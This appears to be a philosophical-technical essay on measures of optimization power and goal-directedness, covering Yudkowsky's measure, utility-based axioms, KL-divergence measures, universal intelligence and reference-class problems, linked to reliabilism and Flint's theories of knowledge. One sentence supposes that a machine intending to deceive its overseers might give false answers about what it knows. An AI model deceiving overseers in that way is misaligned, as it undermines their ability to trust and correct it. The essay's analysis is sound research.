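Whether a system qualifies under this definition depends on the given ordering. A ball in a valley usually rolls past the bottom and up the other side before it settles. If we rank its states by how low the ball is, it sometimes moves down the ordering, but if we rank them by how much energy it has lost to friction, it moves only up. Any system that never returns to an earlier state moves up *some* ordering, since we can rank its states by when it reaches them. If any ordering were allowed, even billiard balls would qualify until they came to rest.

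Dovetail reserves the word "optimizer" for cases where we can attribute a system's optimization to a particular region of it. When a robot moves a ball around a valley, that region is presumably the robot. But the definition doesn't include a method for finding the region. Removing parts to see whether the optimization stops won't always find it, because removing Filan's liver would stop Filan from optimizing even though the liver isn't the optimizer.

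## Measures designed to remove the arbitrary choices

Flint's definition removes one choice, the boundary around the optimizer. Other proposals remove different ones.

### Putting utilities into the formula

Yudkowsky's formula uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it has to use an outcome's rarity as a proxy for its value. A utility function could supply the missing information by giving each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the action with the higher expected utility. Like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, these numbers have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying them all by 2 or adding 100 to each doesn't change the agent's preferences, so it shouldn't change a good measure of optimization either.

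*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers two ways of using utilities and rejects both. One, from John Wentworth, turns utilities into probabilities, so that each extra unit of expected utility counts as one bit. But doubling all the utilities then doubles the number of bits.

The other measure counts utility upwards from the worst outcome. Its score is −log₂ of the share of the baseline's total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. The best contributes 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 changes that share to 1,004/3,007 and nearly doubles the score, to 1.58 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects to this sensitivity, but wrongly claims that a bad enough outcome would push the score towards zero. The score actually approaches Yudkowsky's. The measure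 also fails when there are only two outcomes, because the better one contributes the whole total. A robot that tidies a room therefore always scores 0 bits.

### Six conditions and a proof

A 2023 sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from conditions that a measure should meet. The measure takes a baseline distribution, the distribution that an action leads to, and a utility function, and it should behave as follows:

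1. Small changes in any of the three make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change the score.
4. An action with the same expected utility as the baseline scores 0.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If we pick between two actions at random, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely we are to pick each.

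Condition 6 means that we can score each outcome separately and average the scores, as Yudkowsky's measure does. His measure also meets conditions 2 and 3, but not the others. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, getting the middle one for certain is worth 3, and an even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 2. Yet the gamble scores 0.79 bits and the certain result only 0.58. The score can also jump, because if the worst outcome gradually improves, the middle one keeps its 0.58 bits until the two are equally good, and then drops to 0.

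Proposition 1 of the sequel states that a measure meets all six conditions if and only if it is the expected value of a rescaled utility function. Condition 6 makes the score an average of values attached to outcomes. By condition 5, those values must rank gambles exactly as the original utilities do, and a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that they are then the same utilities on another scale. Condition 4 puts the zero of that scale at the baseline's expected utility. All that remains is to choose a unit, for example the distance between the worst outcome and the best:

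score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline) ÷ (utility of the best outcome − utility of the worst)

If utilities run from 0 to 10, the baseline is worth 4 and the action 7, the score is 0.3.

The conditions need one exception that the sequel doesn't mention. If we keep halving someone's utilities, condition 2 keeps the score the same. But the utilities approach 0 for every outcome, and condition 4 then requires a score of 0. So the conditions contradict one another unless we exclude people who are indifferent between all outcomes.

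The sequel adds a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. It counts a rescaled expected utility as uninteresting, because we could just use expected utility. It therefore takes the proposition as fairly strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven conditions. That conclusion depends partly on judgment. The formula above seems weird, since adding an impossible outcome worth −90 would cut the score from 0.3 to 0.03. But we could instead divide by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, much as the 2012 proposal did with an agent's options. Impossible outcomes would then make no difference, and the score would give the action's distance from what usually happens. Some people would find that useful, although the score is undefined when the baseline result is certain, because the standard deviation is then zero.

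One reader questioned conditions 4 and 5. Suppose someone who wants money can take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, condition 5 gives it the higher score, even though the robbery may be harder to pull off. Someone replied that we may want to give credit only for *useful* optimization. That is reasonable to measure, but it differs from what Yudkowsky was measuring.

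We measure the score from the baseline's expected utility, whichever unit we choose. With utilities, we therefore no longer need to use rarity as a proxy for value, but we still need a baseline.

### The least change that does as well

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up condition 6. His proposal starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the baseline, whether or not the disturbance is useful. It then credits the action only with the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility.

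The sequel measures disturbance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually shortened to KL divergence. For a baseline p and a new distribution q, it is

D(p‖q) = the sum over all outcomes x of p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x))

This is 0 when the distributions are the same, and it becomes large when q makes something very unlikely that was common under p.

Suppose there are two outcomes, good and bad, and an action raises the chance of the good one from 10% to 50%. The smallest change that does as well is the change to 50% itself, so the score is

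0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) = −0.23 + 0.76 = 0.53 bits

If the chance was already 40%, the same calculation gives 0.03 bits. When expected utility falls, the score is the negative of the smallest change that would restore it, so going from 50% to 10% scores −0.53 bits.

This measure doesn't count changes that don't improve the outcome. If a robot tidies a room and also turns all the pictures to face the wall, and nobody cares about the pictures, turning them doesn't count because a smaller change would have done as well. The measure also meets the first five conditions, according to the sequel. But the baseline still matters just as much, since a 50% chance of success was worth 0.53 bits in one case and 0.03 in the other.

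Garrabrant's measure also introduces a new choice, because there are other ways to measure disturbance. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so if we swap p and q, the score for going from 10% to 50% changes to 0.74 bits. The order matters much more for an action that always succeeds. In the order the sequel uses, a robot that makes a tidy room certain scores infinitely many bits, because q gives no probability to an untidy room and p does. In the other order, if the baseline chance of a tidy room is 1/2,048, the robot scores 11 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure.

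Without condition 6, we can't score a single result, only a set of probabilities. The scores of successive steps also don't add up. Going from 10% to 40% scores 0.33 bits and going from 40% to 50% scores 0.03, for a total of 0.36, but going directly from 10% to 50% scores 0.53. We therefore have to decide whether to count a project as one achievement or two. The sequel leaves sequences of actions to later work.

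### A prior that nobody has to choose

Where there are no records, a baseline comes from somebody's beliefs. The universal prior is meant to replace those beliefs with a general rule that simpler possibilities are more likely. The complexity of a possibility, called its Kolmogorov complexity or K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. Most strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. The prior gives each possibility a weight of 2^−K, so each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight.

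Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used this prior to define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, an environment is a rule that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with total reward never above 1. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = the sum over all computable environments μ of 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

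where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Nobody has to pick the tests or the goals, since the sum includes every computable environment and each one comes with its own rewards. Deep Blue gets a very low score. It does extremely well at chess, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, so chess has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue fails in environments as simple as one that rewards an agent for alternating between "up" and "down". A basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards scores higher.

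The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how hard it is. Legg and Hutter mention a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It has a small weight even though every agent succeeds in it.

We can't calculate these scores, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition needn't be a test. Their framework also assumes we already know which signals pass between the agent and its environment, so we still have to choose the system boundary.

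The rule that simpler is likelier is also questionable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. The rule would be especially odd as a baseline for optimization power. A system that aims for a string of a trillion zeros and produces it scores a trillion bits if all strings of that length are equally likely, but might score only a hundred under the universal prior. The lower score is right if a simple process would have printed zeros anyway, but not if the alternative was a trillion coin tosses. We can't tell from the string's simplicity which of these would have happened without the system.

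### The choice of machine

The shortest program for something depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter define K by a reference machine, a universal computer that can simulate any other, and argue that the choice of machine hardly matters. If one machine can simulate another using a 50-bit program, replacing the second with the first adds at most 50 bits to the complexity of any string, however long.

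A difference of 50 bits matters little when measuring the complexity of a trillion digits. It can matter more when measuring intelligence, because it can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^50, and all the scores lie between 0 and 1.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of universal prior can almost entirely determine which agents score well. They consider an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. A universal prior has to give some weight to every computable environment, but it can give 99.9% of the total to this one. Any agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, regardless of how well they do in other environments.

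The result applies even to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter take AIXI's first action under one prior and then choose another prior under which that action is wrong. AIXI then scores almost 0, while agents that start differently score almost 1. They also show that, with a suitable prior, any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the top score. For example, an agent that does nothing scores near the top if the prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally until the agent does something and then never gives reward again.

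Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural choices, but nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who assigned probabilities to machines based on how easily other machines can imitate them. He looked for a stable set of probabilities, but none exists. We could instead admit only machines that can easily imitate some standard machine, but then we would need to choose the standard. Requiring easy imitation also gives little protection against bad priors. One of Leike and Hutter's priors makes an agent follow a fixed policy unless it expects that policy to earn less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, and the machine behind that prior needs only about ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one.

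Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence scores based on the universal prior are subjective. The prior replaces many choices about environments, goals and probabilities with a single choice of universal Turing machine, but that choice can still produce almost any ranking.

### Comparing a system with random choice

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness against a baseline system that picks each available action equally often, so their measure doesn't depend on what the world would have been like without the system being measured.

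The prediction for a system that pursues a goal uses a number β for skill. In a single decision, it makes the probability of each action proportional to

e^(β × expected utility of the action)

At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β rises, the better actions become more likely, until at infinity the system never makes a mistake. The score uses whichever β predicts best:

goal-directedness = the average of log₂(predicted probability of the action taken) − log₂(1/number of available actions)

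Suppose that, for the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best β is about 0.69, which predicts the right direction with probability 0.8. This prediction averages −0.72 and the random one −1, and the difference is the mouse's 0.28 bits. Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score the same, so the choice of unit doesn't matter. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

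The score proposed by MacDermott and colleagues also removes a choice required by Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agents. That test requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms, meaning the rules by which other variables behave. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same mouse counts as an agent if the model includes these labels but not if it omits them. Their own score is the same in both cases.

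The list of available actions still matters. The mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit only because we listed two actions, left and right. If we add standing still as a third, the mouse scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and with 16 actions it would score 4 bits, although its behaviour is the same. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores as high as one that always gets it, because the measure detects any strong relation to the goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make the score negative in such cases.

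They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one extra square up. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The scores below use natural logarithms, as the paper does, so each unit is about 1.44 bits.

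In one experiment, the agent took a random action some of the time and its best action otherwise. Its score for the actual goal was 2.4 with 10% random actions, 0.20 with 50%, and almost zero with 70%. When a neural network searched for whichever goal best predicted the agent's behaviour, the scores at the same three levels were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10.

In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the goal covered between one and four squares.

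| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores for the actual goal fall as the goal gets bigger, apart from a small rise at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The scores for the best goal found stay high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those. With four squares, the same behaviour scores 18.9 if we describe the goal broadly and 35.4 if we describe it narrowly.

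With a one-square goal, the search should have found a score of at least 37.8, because the actual goal was one of the possibilities. Its best score was 34.3, so these figures are only lower limits.

The drop from 37.8 for an optimal agent to 2.4 for one with 10% random actions is also surprisingly steep. This is probably because the formula makes serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones, but an agent that sometimes acts at random is as likely to make a mistake next to the cliff as anywhere else. Someone who assumed that mistakes happen at random would predict this agent much better and might call it strongly goal-directed. The assumption about how an imperfect agent makes mistakes is therefore another choice built into the formula.

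### Later work

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the measure using variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese, nothing the mouse does makes it more likely to get any, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. In both cases the score is 0. That seems acceptable if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because behaviour provides no evidence about a goal when all behaviour serves it equally well.

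A 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Rajcic and Søgaard describe, is meant to separate wanting a goal from being able to reach it. Investigators first estimate an agent's abilities in controlled settings, then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might find the cheese only 60% of the time and still be doing all it can. This standard is more realistic than a perfect agent, but it depends on which abilities the investigators test.

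*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's behaviour, including in changed surroundings and on tasks with several goals, and also probes its internal representations. These probes might show which of two goals an agent is pursuing when both would lead to the same behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either kind of evidence can settle what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This goes a little too far, because once we have specified the actions, a goal and a rule for mistakes, how well they predict the mouse's behavior is a matter of fact. But they are right that the goal needs a description, which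 we can always make more or less specific. Offering the mouse some bread would help to show whether only cheese will do, but not whether it wants cheese in general or only the kinds it has been offered.

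## What the two problems share and where they differ

We can write both quantities as conditional probabilities:

reliability of T = P(the belief is true | T)

OP(x) = −log₂ P(the outcome is at least as good as x | B)

The bar means "given". T is a process type, and B is the situation that supplies the baseline, such as a flat with no robot in it. The number depends on what we write after the bar, and neither the belief nor the outcome determines what we should write there.

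Conee and Feldman liken choosing a process type by context to choosing a reference class, which is close to half of this comparison. Beebe went further and borrowed his rule for choosing a process type from work on the reference-class problem. None of them discusses optimization power, so the case for including it in the comparison has to rest on the formulas.

Suppose we condition on a description complete enough to settle the result. The probability that the belief is true is then 1 or 0, which is the single-case problem. For optimization power, a complete description includes the optimizer and settles that x happens. An outcome at least as good as x is then certain, so the score is −log₂ 1, or 0 bits. If the optimizer's results vary and we compare them with its own usual results, its score averages at most 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, however skilful it is.

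At the other extreme, the type "forming a belief" gives every belief the same rating. Similarly, a baseline of random arrangements of atoms doesn't depend on where anyone is, so a taco scores the same in Berkeley as in the desert. This baseline also makes the differences between results tiny relative to their scores. Suppose a random arrangement has one chance in 2^1,000,000 of forming a room at all, and one in 2,048 of those rooms is tidy. An untidy room then scores 1,000,000 bits and a tidy one 1,000,011. The robot still adds 11 bits, but they are about 0.001% of the total.

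Between the extremes, pooling cases averages their truth-ratios and baseline probabilities, but not their bits, because bits are logarithmic. If the robot scores 1 bit in half of all homes and 11 bits in the other half, its average is 6 bits, but it scores only 2 if we pool the homes into one baseline. The pooled score can never exceed the average, so an observer who can't tell the homes apart will tend to assign the robot fewer bits.

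### Hájek's argument

We might hope to escape the problem by changing what we mean by "probability", for example from a frequency to a degree of belief. Hájek argues that each of the main interpretations has its own version of the problem:

- If a probability is a frequency, we need to know in which class.
- On the classical interpretation, it is a share of equally possible cases, and we need to know how to divide up the cases.
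- On the logical interpretation, it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, and we need to know which evidence.
- If it is a propensity, it belongs to a kind of set-up, and we need to know which features define the kind.
- If it is a degree of belief that should match the statistics, we need to know which statistics.

Some versions of these interpretations avoid the problem. A very permissive subjectivist requires only that our degrees of belief don't contradict one another. We could then give the 70-year-old smoker a 5% or a 95% chance of reaching 80, as long as our other beliefs were consistent with it. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why probability should guide what we do.

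*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies his argument to a proposal to treat an individual's chances as credences (degrees of belief) instead of propensities. It argues that the change doesn't help because we would still need to know which objective facts should constrain the credences.

Hájek separates two questions. The metaphysical one is what the woman's probability of reaching 80 *is*. He answers that probability is always relative to a condition, so she has one probability given her age and another given her age and her smoking, and there is no further fact about which is hers. Asking for her chance without specifying a class is like asking how far away Paris is without saying from where.

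Textbooks usually define P(A | B) as P(A and B) ÷ P(B), which makes unconditional probability basic. Hájek makes conditional probability basic instead. This suits optimization power, because the textbook ratio is undefined when P(B) is 0. Someone who is certain that the robot is in the flat gives "no robot" a probability of 0, but can still sensibly ask how likely a tidy room would be without it.

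The other question is epistemological. The woman needs to know which of her conditional probabilities to use when deciding how much to save for her eighties. Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem when we predict many individual chances at once, but can't solve it for one individual. Suppose two models sort patients into different classes, and for the same 10,000 patients one predicts a 60% chance of recovery and the other 80%. If about 8,000 recover, the first model was wrong about the group. With only one patient, either outcome would be compatible with both models.

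A reliabilist could compare process types in this way and discard those that predict badly. But Dutant and Olsson's maple grove example shows that the best prediction of whether a belief is true can depend on luck, so better predictions may not help us identify which beliefs are justified.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Hájek's answer to the metaphysical question works better for optimization power than for reliabilism. "The robot scores 11 bits compared with a flat that has no robot" is complete without an absolute score. But a theory of justification is supposed to let us decide whether to call Smith's belief justified, and we can't decide that from "Smith's belief is justified relative to judging by leaf shape", because the same belief is unjustified relative to naming a tree behind a solid obstruction.

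A measure of optimization power can do without a principled choice of baseline only until somebody acts on it. Suppose a landlord will pay for any cleaning robot that achieves at least 5 bits. The robot qualifies if he compares the room with an empty flat, but not if he compares it with a flat whose occupant tidies every other day. He now needs a principled way to choose the baseline, and saying that each score is relative to one doesn't give him that. Bishop found a similar problem for reliabilism's rivals, which have to choose among reference classes once somebody's evidence includes conflicting frequencies.

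Reliabilism also has a fixed standard, truth, which optimization power lacks. We can group Paula's optimistic beliefs with thousands of correct calculations, but no description of the process will make those beliefs true. If the robot's owner prefers a messy room, however, a tidy one ranks last, and the score falls from 11 bits to 0 with the same baseline. A complete statement of optimization power therefore has to include a preference ordering. Reliabilists face a mild version of this problem when a belief can be nearly right. If someone judges that it is 20 degrees outside and it is 21, we have to decide whether the belief counts as true.

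The formulas also differ in that reliability is the chance of success *with* the process, while optimization power depends on the chance of success *without* the optimizer. In a town with four wet days a year, a man who predicts a dry day every morning is right 98.9% of the time. His method is very reliable, but it adds nothing to what anyone there would have assumed. The gambler who wins at roulette scores 5.2 bits of optimization power, but his method fails 36 times out of 37. If we know both chances, we can see that he contributed nothing, because a number chosen at random would also have won once in 37 spins.

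Reliabilists can also appeal to mechanism. Lyons's rule, for example, leaves out the clean window in front of Smith. The formula for optimization power, by contrast, includes only the result, the ordering and the baseline. A robot that plans its work scores the same as one that follows a fixed track if they leave the room in the same state. Opening up the robot might show what it is trying to achieve, which would help with the ordering, but we can't learn from its program whether the flat has a tidy occupant.

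The two problems also require us to ignore different facts. A reliabilist has to ignore lucky surroundings, such as the maple grove. When we score the robot, we should keep the surroundings and ignore the robot, because it deserves less credit if the flat would have been tidy without it. So a rule that works for one problem may not work for the other.

### Comparing different systems

If every score comes with its baseline, can we still say that one system is a stronger optimizer than another? For systems with the same goal in the same surroundings, we sometimes can. Suppose three robots produce these results:

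| Robot | Untidy | Tidy | Spotless | At least tidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 60% | 70% |

A is more likely than B to leave the room at least tidy, and more likely to leave it spotless. Since a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one, A's average score is at least as high as B's on every baseline.

Whether A or C scores higher depends on the baseline. If a tidy room scores t bits and a spotless one s bits, A averages 0.4t + 0.5s and C averages 0.1t + 0.6s, so C scores higher whenever s is more than three times t. Suppose half of all rooms would be at least tidy without a robot, and a quarter would be spotless. Then t is 1 and s is 2, so A averages 1.4 bits and C averages 1.3. If only one room in 1,024 would be spotless, s rises to 10, so A averages 5.4 bits and C averages 6.1.

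This generalises to any finite list of ranked outcomes. One system averages at least as many bits as another on *every* baseline if and only if, for each outcome, it is at least as likely to achieve something that good. If it is less likely to reach some level, it averages fewer bits on a baseline that gives nearly all the probability to the outcome just below that level and the rest to the best outcome. On that baseline, every outcome at or above the level gets the same large score and every outcome below it gets 0, so a system's average depends only on how often it reaches the level.

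So if we know how often each system achieves each outcome, we can rank some pairs of systems without choosing a baseline, but ranking others, including A and C, requires one.

Comparing truth-ratios requires similar care when people form beliefs in different conditions. Suppose Anna correctly identifies 99% of birds in good light and 70% in bad light, while Ben identifies 95% and 60%. Anna is better in both, but if 80% of her sightings are in bad light and only 10% of his are, her overall truth-ratio is 75.8% and his is 91.5%. Comparing them separately in each kind of light avoids the mistake of ranking Ben above Anna.

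Systems with different goals are much harder to compare. Suppose a chess program scores 20 bits against a baseline of random legal moves, and the robot scores 11 bits against an empty flat. If we change the program's baseline to a club player who beats the same opponent half the time, the program scores 1 bit and the robot ranks higher. No baseline covers both tasks, so we have to choose one for each, and we can produce either ranking by changing our choice.

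The bits compare what programs achieved, so two copies of one program would also get different scores if we gave the first an easy goal and the second a nearly impossible one, although neither copy is better. An openly relative measure is therefore good enough for choosing a cleaning robot for a particular flat, provided we know what the flat is like without one, but not for showing that chess programs are stronger optimizers than cleaning robots.

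### Knowledge as a physical phenomenon

Flint's definition of an optimizing system doesn't require us to find the optimizer. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) looks for a similar definition of knowledge. He imagines a closed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and someone who claims that knowledge is accumulating in one part of it. He wants to say what this claim means "at the level of physics", without assuming that we know where the agents and computers are.

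Flint's reason is partly practical. He wants to find out whether a robot vacuum has come to understand human psychology by examining its insides, because a machine that meant to deceive us might give false answers. His project is also more ambitious than reliabilism, because it starts only with physical states, while reliabilism avoids epistemic terms but still refers to beliefs.

Flint tries four definitions and finds a counterexample to each. Under the first, knowledge accumulates when part of the world comes to resemble the whole, as a map resembles a coast. This definition fails because a map in a computer's memory doesn't look like the coast.

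The second uses mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing tells us about the state of another:

I(M; W) = H(M) + H(W) − H(M, W)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, and a computer finds it and records its position W in a blank memory M. Before the search, M and W have no mutual information. Afterwards, M and W each have 3 bits of entropy and their joint entropy is also 3 bits, so their mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits.

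This calculation already depends on a reference class. A single arrangement of the container has no mutual information, so we have to imagine many runs and decide what varies between them. If the object is in the same place every time, H(W) is 0 and so is the mutual information, even though the computer records the place correctly.

Flint's counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the Earth leaves tiny traces on its surface, so the rock gains an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, but it hardly seems to know about them. The example doesn't state how finely to describe the rock. One commenter says the rock has this knowledge if we treat it as a quantum object, but not if we treat it as an ordinary one. Flint accepts that somebody could in principle extract the information, but he wants a definition of knowledge that covers only what a system is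 ready to act on.

Even if we describe the rock's surface in full detail, the amount of information it carries about the Earth depends on what else we take as given. Suppose light from the Earth and light from elsewhere each carry a 0 or a 1, and the surface records only whether the two match. This record gives us one bit about the Earth if we know what the other light carried, but no information if the other light is random and unknown.

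Another of Flint's counterexamples concerns self-knowledge. A thing's mutual information with itself is its entropy, so a rock is already a perfect map of itself, and a computer that studies its own circuits and stores a diagram of them appears to learn nothing. To describe the computer as learning, we have to choose a boundary between the part that stores the diagram and the circuits that the diagram shows.

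The third definition counts only information in a digital abstraction layer, which is a way of grouping physical states so that we can predict the next group from the current one without knowing the exact state. The zeros and ones in a computer's memory form such a layer, because we can predict what the program does next without tracking each electron. The rule excludes the rock's scattered traces and gives us a principled way to choose a level of description, much as Lyons's algorithms do.

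The definition can fit more than one level. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, people have built patterns whose large "cells" each contain thousands of ordinary ones and obey the same rules. The ordinary grid and the grid of large cells both allow the prediction that the definition requires.

Flint's own objection is that a computer that merely records everything gains more information than a person who forgets what she saw but builds a useful model from it. Processing a recording can't add information about the world, and it usually throws some away. We still think the model contains more knowledge because we have in mind things someone might want to do with it, so the missing choice is a goal. Flint makes a similar point by comparing a piece of wood, carved night after night with the Moon's position, to a textbook on Newtonian mechanics. The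 carving is simpler, but the textbook would let its reader do far more.

### Knowledge that nobody uses

The fourth definition measures knowledge by its effect on action. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, describes a go-kart that uses a camera to plan its way round a right-hand bend. At the last moment, we swap the bend for a left-hand one. The kart does worse than if the bend had been left-hand all along, and Flint uses the shortfall to measure what the kart had learned. A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, so the swap makes no difference. Adding a recorder doesn't change how this kart drives, so the test handles the case where the third definition failed.

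The test requires a measure of performance, a set of substitute bends and a time to make the swap. We had to make very similar choices to measure optimization power. If we replaced the right-hand bend with a slightly gentler one, the kart might do almost as well as before, and we would conclude that it had learned almost nothing.

Flint gives up this definition because of a counterexample in which a ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depends on the map, yet it would be strange to deny that the crew had gained knowledge. One commenter suggests that we call the map knowledge because we expect people to be able to read maps. If so, we can't tell whether the map contains knowledge without considering who beyond the ship might read it.

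We could instead ask what would have happened if the ship had survived. In a reply to another reader, Flint imagines that the ship was heading into a storm certain to destroy it. We would then have to leave the storm out of the situations we consider, and we can't justify that from the ship's physical state. A reliabilist has the same difficulty when deciding whether to count the next county's barns.

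### Whether dependence on description makes a phenomenon unnatural

Flint wonders whether knowledge is real, meaning a fundamental feature of every system that can pursue goals effectively. His counterexamples might suggest that it isn't, since how much a thing knows depends on how we describe it. A commenter argues that particles represent a fact only within an "interpretative frame". Flint replies by asking whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artifact inscribed so that any intelligent species could decode it.

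There seems to be a difference between the artifact and the rock, even if every message needs a decoder. Suppose the artifact carries a message of 10,000 random-looking bits, and many decoders of about 500 bits can recover it. A decoder that "finds" this message in the rock would need about 10,000 bits, because it would have to contain the message itself. The same test identifies a preference made up to fit a sequence of coin flips. Changing the programming language alters these lengths by at most a fixed amount, so we can still distinguish the artifact from the rock if the message is long enough.

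Velocity is also relative. A passenger walking forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the track. Motion is still a natural phenomenon, and each velocity is a matter of fact once we choose what to measure it against. A truth-ratio is likewise a matter of fact once we fix the type and the range of situations.

Velocities are much easier to convert between frames of reference than reliability or optimization power are between reference classes. To convert a velocity relative to a train into one relative to the track, we need only the train's speed. To go from the reliability of "seeing" to that of "seeing in good light", we need new data about how often people are right, and to change the baseline for optimization power, we may need a new set of probabilities. Physics also restricts which frames of reference are useful, while any collection of cases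 can serve as a reference class. The comparison with velocity shows that relative quantities can be natural, but not that reliability and optimization power are as orderly as velocity.

Flint gives a reason to be cautious about identifying natural classes by which ones people keep using. Once people build systems around an idea of a natural class, those systems change the world, and later observers find data that fit the idea. Carpenters make chairs for people who want chairs, so the world contains many chairs and few things halfway between a chair and a table. If courts and newspapers sorted all testimony into "seen" and "heard about", witnesses might learn to report their beliefs that way, and those types would come to look more natural.

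Explanatory value is a better test than popularity. Kornblith's argument from the study of animal behaviour gives some reason to think that reliable belief formation is a natural phenomenon. But biologists can correctly explain the same behaviour by a broad ability or a narrow one. A reliabilist still has to choose between them, because an animal may be much better at one than at the other.
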